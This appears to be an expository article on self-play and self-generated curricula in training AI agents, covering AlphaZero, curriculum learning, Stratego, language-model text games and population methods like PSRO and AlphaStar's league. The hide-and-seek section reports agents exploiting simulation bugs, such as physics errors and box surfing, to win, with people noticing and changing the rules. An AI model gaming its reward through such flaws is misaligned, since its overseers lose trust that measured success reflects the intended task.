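# Self-play and self-generated curricula in training AI agents, and the supervision they still need

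## What self-generated training is and what counts as supervision

Self-generated training is a family of methods in which an AI system produces some of the challenges it practises on, such as opponents, problems or whole simulated worlds. In most machine learning, people supply this material by collecting examples, writing exercises or building simulators. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes a progression from hand-written rules of thumb to programs that choose which examples to learn from, and places self-play at the end of it. Self-generated training is attractive because human teachers are slow and expensive, and a learner may outgrow them.

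### Ordinary training, with chess as the example

The simplest way to train a chess program is supervised learning. People assemble pairs of inputs and correct outputs, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts a neural network to make its outputs match the labels. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained Maia-3 this way on games between people on the website Lichess. The input is a board position and the two players' ratings, and the label is the move the person made. Maia-3 predicts that move 57.1% of the time. Because it is trained only to match human moves, it learns blunders as well as good moves.

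Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of correct answers. The agent acts in an environment, which in chess consists of the board, the rules and the other player. It chooses each move using a policy, which is usually a neural network. At some point it receives a numerical reward, which in chess is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The algorithm then makes the choices that led to higher reward more likely. Nobody has to know the best move in any position, but the reward carries little information. A single number covers a whole game, and a beginner that loses every game gets the same −1 whatever it tries.

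Language models start instead with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. The resulting network, called the base model, has some knowledge of the subjects that writing covers, including chess, and further training starts from this model.

One common kind of further training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. People supply a collection $D$ of questions $x$ with known answers $y^*$. The model, with policy $\pi_\theta$, writes its own reasoning and an answer $y$, and the checking program returns a reward $r(y, y^*)$, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average reward, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write as

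$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(y,y^*)\,].$$

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three small language models on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 when the model's move matched the puzzle's known best move. Two of the three models made no progress. A graded reward worked better. It came from a separate chess network that had learned from 15 billion move evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. Even so, every model levelled off at solving 25 to 30% of puzzles, while a chess program rated 1800 solves about two thirds. The base models seem to have been the problem. When given a position and a few legal moves, they never correctly worked out the resulting position. A reward can only strengthen something the model already does some of the time, so the choice of tasks matters a great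 deal. The oldest idea about choosing them is to begin with easy ones.

### When people put the tasks in order

In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a small network on an artificial grammar and argued that such a network succeeds by "starting small". But in 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that networks did better when they saw complex sentences from the start. They suspected that earlier studies had stopped training those networks too soon, as *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023) recounts.

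Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea its name and a definition. Let $P(z)$ be the distribution of examples the learner must eventually master. At stage $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, each example $z$ carries a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1, and the learner trains on

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z).$$

This sequence is a curriculum if the variety of examples (the entropy of $Q_\lambda$) keeps rising and no example's weight ever falls. So training starts with easy examples and adds harder ones without removing any. At $\lambda = 1$, all weights equal 1 and the learner trains on the real task.

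In their clearest experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to sort small grey images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy stage contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The best results came from spending half of the 256 allowed passes on that stage before switching to the full variety. A network trained on both sets mixed together did worse, so the curriculum did not help simply by supplying more examples. In a second experiment, on Wikipedia text, they began with the 5,000 most frequent words and added 5,000 on each pass, up to 20,000. The curriculum version trailed for about a billion updates, then moved ahead and finished with a small but real gain. Its final error, measured as the average logarithm of the rank it gave the correct next word, was 2.78, compared with 2.83 without the curriculum.

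People decided what counted as easy, and Bengio and colleagues say they fixed the pace "arbitrarily". A chess coach does the same thing when planning a course that goes from mates in one move to mates in two and then to whole games. The coach has to guess, before the first lesson, how fast the pupil will improve.

That guess becomes outdated as the learner improves. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for language models, has the model attempt the same problem several times and strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. Once the model solves every mate in one, all its attempts score 1, none beats the average, and it learns nothing from the exercise. If the exercises are too hard, all the attempts score 0 and it again learns nothing. The useful exercises are the ones the model solves only some of the time,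 and these change as it improves. A fixed list also runs out, leaving the learner with nothing harder to do.

How much this matters in practice depends on the kind of training. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) compared four schedules for teaching language models to reason. A schedule that adapted to the model learned fastest and ended highest, followed by fixed easy-to-hard order, random order, and hard-to-easy order. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracks the drift by ranking problems once by the starting model's success rate, then re-testing the next 500 in line at six points during training to see how well the old ranking still fits. However, *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent gain from re-ranking examples partway through distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. A likely reason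 for the difference is that the teacher gives the student a usable correction even on an example it could never have solved alone, so a badly placed example does less harm. Consistent with this, *Level Up* (2026) describes curriculum learning as a niche technique with several negative results, whose recent gains come from areas such as reinforcement learning and the later training of language models.

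### When the system makes the challenges

Re-ranking keeps a list current, but somebody still has to write the list. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call this bottleneck "the problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, because researchers were building environments by hand, much as studios build video games, and could not keep it up indefinitely. They use the board game Go to illustrate a way out. In a solitaire version, one player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game on the same board is difficult enough to have occupied people for millennia.

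Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. When one player finds a better strategy, the other faces a new problem, so a researcher doesn't have to change the task as in an ordinary curriculum. Difficulty then follows ability without anyone measuring either, and the sequence has no fixed end. They did not think this guaranteed progress, since the challenges can also repeat in a cycle.

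Challenges of this kind come from three sources. The first is an opponent, usually a copy or an earlier version of the learner. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing itself, so it always faced a player of its own strength. The second is a task-setter that invents problems for a solver. It can be a separate learner or a second role of the same model. In Absolute Zero, a single language model writes programming exercises and then attempts them. The third is an evolving population of environments, such as mazes or obstacle courses. A program makes altered copies of an environment, keeps the variants that suit the current agents, and alters those again.

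### Six ways in for people

External supervision is anything from outside the learning loop that shapes training, so a program that learns without human examples can still be supervised. People supply it in six ways. They write the rules of the world in which the agent acts, set the goal or win condition, define the space from which tasks come, choose the starting data or starting model, and provide the check on answers. They also tune settings, add filters, and decide when to stop, based on the results they see. This last input is the easiest to miss because it seldom appears in descriptions of the algorithm.

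Maia-3 and AlphaZero are useful to compare because both play chess, but only Maia-3 learned from people's games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero.

| Entry point | Maia-3 (human games) | AlphaZero (self-play) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the world | A board encoding and a move format; the recorded games already obey the rules | A complete and exact rule program, in use throughout training |
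| Goal | Match the move a person made | Win; overlong games count as draws |
| Space of tasks | Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, re-balanced across skill levels | Positions that arise in its own games |
| Starting data or model | The human games | No games; a network with random settings |
| Check on answers | The recorded move | The rules, applied to the final position |
| Choices from watching results | Eight board positions as input, after trials of other lengths; no moves made under time pressure | Search settings from the tuning of an earlier program; training length and learning rates |

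Self-play needs no starting data from humans. AlphaZero trained on 44 million chess games, none of which involved a human player. After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program at the time.

In the row for rules, AlphaZero needs more from people than Maia-3 does. Maia-3 can learn how a knight moves from the records of human games alone. AlphaZero can't finish a training game without a program that determines which moves are legal, when the game is over and who has won. The same program also provides the check on answers. AlphaZero therefore replaces human games with an exact simulator that people had to write. Writing one for chess is a small job, but no such simulator exists for most of what people would like an AI system to do.

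Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as starting *tabula rasa*, with no knowledge of the domain except the rules. Marcus (2018) objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that this overstates the case. Programmers built in the tree search it uses to look ahead, and they chose a network structure suited to board patterns. AlphaGo Zero, its Go-only predecessor, also had special handling for the board's symmetries. Marcus concluded that part of the success came from this built-in structure.

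That seems right as a point about blank slates, but it matters less for the amount of supervision. AlphaZero dropped the symmetry handling, and Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They also kept the same settings, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. When they tried a different encoding of moves for chess and shogi, the results barely changed. So people did most of the work Marcus lists only once, and for each game they mainly had to supply the rules and a way to encode them.

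A second chess program from Monroe and colleagues shows why the sixth entry point should have its own row. They trained it by plain supervised learning on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, had played against itself. The data contains no human moves, but people chose which games to include. They kept only games played after Leela's strength had levelled off, and someone had to check the record of its progress to find that point.

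A language model that invents its own exercises starts from a base model trained on human writing, whereas AlphaZero started from random weights. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to make up questions without giving them examples. The questions differed markedly between models, which the researchers attributed to pretraining. Zhao and colleagues say their method shifts "the burden of scaling data away from human experts" and onto the task-setting model and its environment. People built both, so the method still depends on human work.

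Does self-generated training remove the inputs people used to supply, or does it move them from examples and task lists into rules, answer checks, starting models and decisions made during training?

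## Learning by playing against copies of oneself

Programs have learned board games from their own play since the 1950s. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces. He had two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move while Beta kept its weights fixed, and when Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a neural network that played backgammon. It forecast the result from each position and adjusted each forecast towards the one it made a turn later. After about 1.5 million games against itself, it played nearly as well as the best human players.

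Both programs relied on features people had chosen, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues note in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). DeepMind's early versions of AlphaGo, one of which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, also began by learning to predict human experts' moves. AlphaGo Zero uses neither hand-chosen features nor expert moves.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

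AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. The network takes a board position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

The list $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, as a quick guess at where to play. The number $v$ is a forecast of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training starts with random $\theta$, so both outputs are useless at first.

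Before each move, the program improves on the quick guess with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations on an internal board. Each simulation starts from the current position and keeps following the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average forecast from earlier simulations that went through the move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. The right-hand term favours moves with high $P$ but shrinks as $N$ grows, so the search soon concentrates on moves with high $Q$. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

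AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new distribution, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program draws its move at random from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and after that it plays the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates close to zero.

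At the end of the game, a rule program determines the winner. Every position in the game then gets a label $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ penalises bad forecasts. If the network forecast 0.2 for a player who won, the term equals 0.64. The middle term penalises the network's quick guess for differing from the search. If the search split its visits 70%, 20% and 10% among three moves while the network gave them 40%, 40% and 20%, this term would be 0.99. It would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term keeps the network's weights small, which discourages it from memorising recent games.

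The updated network then guides the next round of searches. This loop works because a network plays much better with search than without it, so there are always better moves for it to imitate. In a tournament after training, the network was rated 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four.

In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network generated training games only after it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best version. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network. It also ran half as many search simulations per move. Because chess and shogi can end in draws, it predicted the average result of a game instead of the chance of winning.

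| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which started from human games |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
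| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo, a champion program |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero trained quickly partly because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the training games. Plaat credits AlphaZero with showing that one program could be both general and strong, when the best chess and shogi programs had until then relied on methods specific to each game.

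The AlphaGo Zero team trained a network of the same design on human games to test what those games would have added. This network predicted expert moves better than the self-taught one, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn in Go, surprisingly late.

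### Why a copy makes a useful opponent

A learner can tell a good choice from a bad one only if the two lead to different results, and how often they do depends on the opponent. Suppose a chess program tries a new opening that makes it 100 Elo points stronger. Ignoring draws, a player with a lead of $d$ points wins with probability $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. Against an opponent that was its equal, the new opening raises the program's chance of winning from 50% to 64%. Against one rated 800 points lower, the chance rises only from 99.0% to 99.4%.

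| Opponent | Wins per 1,000 games, old opening | Wins per 1,000 games, new opening | Games needed with each opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 800 points weaker | 990 | 994 | about 3,300 |
| A copy of the learner | 500 | 640 | about 100 |
| Fixed, 800 points stronger | 10 | 17 | about 1,900 |

The last column gives the number of games needed for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from luck. Against the copy, the improvement is detectable after about 100 games. Against the weak opponent it is barely detectable, because the program wins nearly every game whichever opening it plays.

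A fixed opponent of the right strength would work just as well for a while. But once the learner has gained 800 points, that opponent is as weak as the weak opponent in the table, while a copy improves at the same rate as the learner. AlphaZero depends less on this effect than the example suggests, because its search also gives it a target for every move. Even so, it learns to make forecasts from game results, and it learns little from them if one side always wins.

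A learner playing against copies of itself wins about half the time whether or not it is improving, so researchers have to measure its progress separately, usually by testing it against older versions or outside programs. The copies can also keep cycling through the same strategies, or share a weakness that neither exploits.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, applied self-play to a simulated physical world rather than a board game. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played among random walls, with boxes and ramps they could move and lock in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. An agent lost 10 points for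 leaving the play area, and no agent was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to move a ramp up to a shelter and jump in. After only 10 million more games, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building.

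The researchers expected no further strategies after this. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts but not the box surfing.

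Other tricks exploited faults in the simulation, and Packt Hub lists several from OpenAI's account. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. Without the penalty for leaving the area, hiders sometimes took a box and ran endlessly with it. A competitive reward is the same whether an agent wins through a clever strategy or a bug, so people had to notice such behaviour and decide whether to change the rules.

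The sequence of strategies also depended on how people had designed the environment and the training. Fewer stages appeared when Baker and colleagues randomised the environment less. Changing the minimum number of long boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of one per team, could greatly increase the training needed. The standard run, with batches of 64,000 samples, learned to defend against ramps in 34 hours, but runs with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached that stage.

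Competition needed less guidance than rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, the alternative the researchers tried. That method produced a lot of box-moving only when they measured unfamiliarity by box positions alone.

The agents had trouble reusing what they had learned. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks in the same world, and on three they did slightly better than untrained networks. On a shelter-building task they learned slightly more slowly than an untrained network, despite having built shelters for hundreds of millions of games. The researchers suspected that the skills were too entangled with the original game to separate.

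### Ataraxos and hidden information

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces fight. More than $10^{33}$ arrangements are possible, compared with 1,326 starting hands in Texas hold'em poker. DeepMind (2022) explained that AlphaZero's methods do not transfer easily to Stratego because players can bluff. The value of a move depends on what the opponent believes about the player's hidden pieces, which in turn depends on how the player would have moved with different pieces. Predictable moves reveal what those pieces are, so good play has to be partly random.

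*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego better than the best people. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn from the results of the same self-play games. In games with hidden information, reinforcing whatever won last time can make the two sides cycle through strategies or play erratically. Ataraxos therefore adds a penalty that pulls its choices towards random play. The penalty and the size of each update both start large and shrink during training. When the penalty shrank too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then stopped improving because its play had lost variety, and it often became easy to exploit.

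After self-play, Ataraxos trains a third network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before a move, it samples many plausible arrangements from this network, simulates play after each candidate move under them, and shifts its move probabilities toward the moves that do better. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which draws on a report in Ars Technica, calls the guessing network the program's key advantage. Sokota and colleagues say the core innovation is shrinking the penalty and update size together. The two accounts are compatible, because the guessing network helps only during play, while the gradual shrinking made the self-play training work.

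Training Ataraxos took 163 million games and one week on 16 graphics processors, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. DeepMind's earlier attempt used about 30 times as many games and did not reach the level of the top players. Ataraxos then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games and knew that the program would not adapt, so the result is better evidence of its strength than a single sitting would have been. Visitors to the 2025 world championship won only 2 of 40 games against it.

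### Language models playing text games

Researchers have also used self-play to train language models, where the aim is better reasoning on other tasks rather than skill at the games. They hope that practice at working out moves will carry over. *SPIRAL* (2025) had a model play both sides of three hand-written text games: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker, and a negotiation over resources. All three are zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and the game program determines the result, so the model needs no answer key. People still have to write the games, however. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to remove that need by having language models write them.

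GameSmith starts from three templates, one for each kind of SPIRAL game. Each template contains fixed code for rewards, for what each player sees, and for hidden information. One language model describes a new game, and another writes the missing functions, which determine what moves are legal, what they do and who has won. The game must then pass automatic replays, which check that it ends, that the rewards sum to zero and that hidden information stays hidden. A model from a different family also writes its own version from the same description. GameSmith rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results, or if it duplicates another game. This process added 26 games to the original three, and GameSmith expanded the collection into 336 variants by changing rules, board sizes and notation.

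With so many variants, a model plays each one only a few times, which makes it hard to judge how good a result is. The training algorithm strengthens the moves of a game in proportion to $R-b$, where $R$ is the result (+1, 0 or −1) and $b$ is a baseline, the result to expect from that seat. The baseline matters because the player who moves first usually has an advantage, even against a copy, and so deserves less credit for a win. SPIRAL keeps a running average for each game and seat. GameSmith combines two estimates:

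$$b = \frac{K'\,\bar{y} + \kappa\, m}{K' + \kappa}.$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average result of the $K'$ other plays of the same game and seat in the current batch, and $m$ is a prediction based on the game's rules and size, fitted to earlier results across the whole collection. With five plays and the main setting of $\kappa = 4$, $\bar{y}$ and $m$ each get half the weight. GameSmith also subtracts a simple estimate of how good the current position is.

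Li and colleagues tested the result on 13 reasoning benchmarks. Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 45.5% on average before training. They first trained it to imitate games that Qwen3-32B, a model eight times its size, played against itself, which raised the score to 62.5%. The smaller model's own self-play then raised it to 64.9%. So 17 of the 19.4 points gained came from imitating a stronger model and 2.4 from self-play. On three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

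The games themselves also matter less than the headline result suggests, since most of the small model's gain seems to have come from the larger model's reasoning. When the same large model provided reasoning on ordinary problems instead, the score was 60.8%, 1.7 points below the result from games. When Li and colleagues kept the game moves but removed the written reasoning, the score fell to 28.8%, well below where the small model had started. The games do have a practical advantage, because they needed no answers and can keep supplying rewards, whereas the ordinary problems came from eight datasets with answers. A wider variety of games also helped. With the amount of training data held constant, the average score after the imitation stage was 59.1% with 4 families of games and 63.5% with 23.

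### How much was built in

AlphaZero had no larger model to imitate, but its search and network design were built in, as Gary Marcus pointed out in 2018. He argued more generally that AI researchers should study which structure is worth building in, rather than trying to minimise built-in structure.

AlphaGo Zero's experiments show how much a self-play program can gain from a search method and network design created by people. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same self-play games. Replacing the older type of network with a newer one added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate networks for choosing moves and forecasting the winner added about 600 more. Search during play added over 2,000 points to the final program's rating.

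Still, none of this structure contains knowledge of how to play Go well. The newer network design came from image recognition, and DeepMind used the same search method in chess and shogi.

AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2020, learns a substitute for those rules. It converts the position into a list of numbers, and a learned function predicts how a move will change that list and whether it will bring a reward. The search runs on these predictions. Training adjusts the whole system so that its predictions several moves ahead match what happened in the real game. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, for which its search had no rules to use.

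So a program can plan without being given the rules. This doesn't answer Marcus's main point, since people still designed the tree search and the networks. People also still had to provide a simulator of the environment MuZero learned to predict. Its training games took place in a real chess program, which supplied the legal moves at each turn and the result.

### What people supplied

The six entry points look different once self-play leaves the chessboard.

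| Entry point | Hide-and-seek | Ataraxos | GameSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the world | A physics simulator with objects to move and lock | A fast Stratego simulator, including tournament limits on chasing | Fixed template code; a language model writes the rest |
| Goal | See or stay unseen, without leaving the area | Capture the flag or leave the opponent no legal move | Win the game, as a way to reason better |
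| Space of tasks | Random rooms with 3 to 9 boxes and 2 ramps | Any legal arrangement of the pieces | Placement, betting and negotiation games |
| Starting data or model | None | None | A pretrained model, and a larger one to imitate |
| Check on answers | A line-of-sight test | The rules | The game program, after replay tests and a second implementation |
| Choices from watching results | Box shapes, locking rules and batch size | Separate settings for arranging and moving; the pace of damping | A hand check of ten games against their descriptions |

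In every case, self-play supplied the opponents and set the difficulty, while people provided a way to decide who had won. GameSmith automates the rules the most, but it needs a pretrained model and a larger teacher, and the other two needed neither.

Besides rules and results, the simulators provided hidden information for training. Ataraxos learned to guess hidden pieces because the simulator could reveal what they were afterward. During training, the hide-and-seek agents' forecasts of future reward used the position of every object, including those the agents couldn't see. A simulator can supply this information without extra labeling, but a real negotiation doesn't reveal the other side's private information when it ends.

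*With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI* (MIT News, 2026) summarises the Ars Technica report as suggesting that Ataraxos could one day help people make real decisions under hidden information. Sokota and colleagues say this applies only to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Accuracy is the harder requirement, because the hide-and-seek agents found errors even in a detailed physics simulator.

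## Cycles, blind spots and populations of opponents

A program can beat its previous version at every step of training without getting better. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that starts with rock and always switches to the move that beats its current one will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it in every game, but the fourth version is the same as the first.

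In 1951 George Brown described fictitious play, a procedure in which the player replies to the average of all its past moves. In the table below, a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. When two replies are equally good, the player picks the one it did not use on the previous turn.

| Round | Reply to latest move | Reply to average of past moves | Running total for the average (rock, paper, scissors) | What a perfect opponent wins per game against that average |
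|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 0.14 |
| 10 | Rock | Paper | 4, 3, 3 | 0.10 |
| 100 | Rock | Paper | 34, 33, 33 | 0.01 |

After round 3, for example, the history holds one rock and two papers. Scissors would beat the papers and lose to the rock, for a net gain of one point in three games. By round 100 the average is almost an even mix of the three moves, which no opponent can beat. But only the average improves, since the move chosen in round 100 is still paper, which scissors always beats. A program that learns this way has to keep its old versions and choose among them at random, or train one network to imitate the mixture.

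The last column measures exploitability. For a game with $n$ players, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average amount a player could gain by changing strategy alone:

$$e = \frac{(b_1 - u_1) + \dots + (b_n - u_n)}{n}.$$

Here $u_1$ is the first player's average payoff, and $b_1$ is what that player would get from the best possible reply if the other players kept their strategies. Exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A program can compute the best reply exactly in small games, but in large ones researchers freeze a policy and train an opponent against it. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

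### The spinning top

Strength is transitive when A beating B and B beating C means that A also beats C. Elo ratings assume this, because they give each player a single number. Rock-paper-scissors is entirely non-transitive, and most games people play seriously have both transitive and non-transitive parts.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that overall strength and cycles combine in the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for strength, and the width at each height stands for how many strategies of that strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle because there are few ways to play superbly or to lose to everyone, but a huge number of ways to be mediocre.

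The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each player first places stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identifying number. The players then look up their numbers in a prearranged table to see who wins, and the loser can resign. No sensible player would do this, but a learning algorithm that starts from random play is not guaranteed to avoid such strategies.

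The shape also suggests how large a population of opponents must be. Suppose strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy below it. If a population contains every strategy in one layer, a newcomer that beats them all must come from a higher layer. A population that starts below the widest layer may therefore need as many members as that layer has strategies, while one that starts above it needs fewer because the layers there are narrower.

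To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents for each of several games. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, which varied by game, populations reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in an artificial game with purely transitive strength, while no population size stopped the cycling in another.

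Training that starts with a strong agent therefore needs fewer opponents, and tree search or imitation of people can produce such an agent. This may be why plain self-play was enough for AlphaZero. However, a designer can't use the theory to choose the number of opponents, because finding the widest layer would require exploring the whole game.

### Past versions and payoff tables

The simplest remedy for cycling is to keep old versions as opponents. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes Digital Red Queen, in which language models write small programs that compete to survive in a shared computer memory, and each new program competes against all the earlier champions. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against saved versions of itself, a league of its strongest versions, and a set of weak players. People wrote the weak players to imitate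 common human habits, which self-play might never produce.

Marc Lanctot and colleagues generalised the idea in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats three steps:

1. Play the existing policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to compute a meta-strategy, which gives the probability of meeting each policy as an opponent.
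3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy, and add it to the table.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the table starts with rock alone and the meta-strategy is always the equilibrium of the current table. The first new policy is paper. Paper beats rock, so the meta-strategy becomes all paper, and the next policy is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is one third each and no new policy can gain anything. PSRO has solved the game with three policies, whereas fictitious play was still slightly off after 100 rounds. Putting all the weight on the newest policy instead would bring back the endless cycle, and weighting all past policies equally would give fictitious play.

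Filling the table takes a lot of computation, since 100 policies per player produce 10,000 entries with two players and a million with three. In a complex game, training also finds only approximate best replies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a new agent trained against frozen policies from several methods. Policies from PSRO and from league training, a related method, were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but the new agent eventually won more than half its games against every one of them.

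### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. A player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human players in 2019.

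AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games between people in the top 22% of players. Vinyals and colleagues explain that random exploration would not have been enough, because an agent that has learned to fight with ground units gets worse when it starts building aircraft. It stays worse until it learns to use them well, which takes thousands of precise steps that it is very unlikely to find by chance. Imitation alone produced an agent better than 84% of ranked players.

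Reinforcement learning then continued in a league of three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Opponents | Joins the league | Returns to the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3) | 35% current main agents; 50% past players, mostly the hardest; 15% old opponents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiters (3) | Current main agents, or earlier versions when it is losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Each time it joins |
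| League exploiters (6) | All past players, mostly the hardest | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | A 25% chance each time it joins |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither has to be good overall. The main agents train against saved copies of both and learn to counter them.

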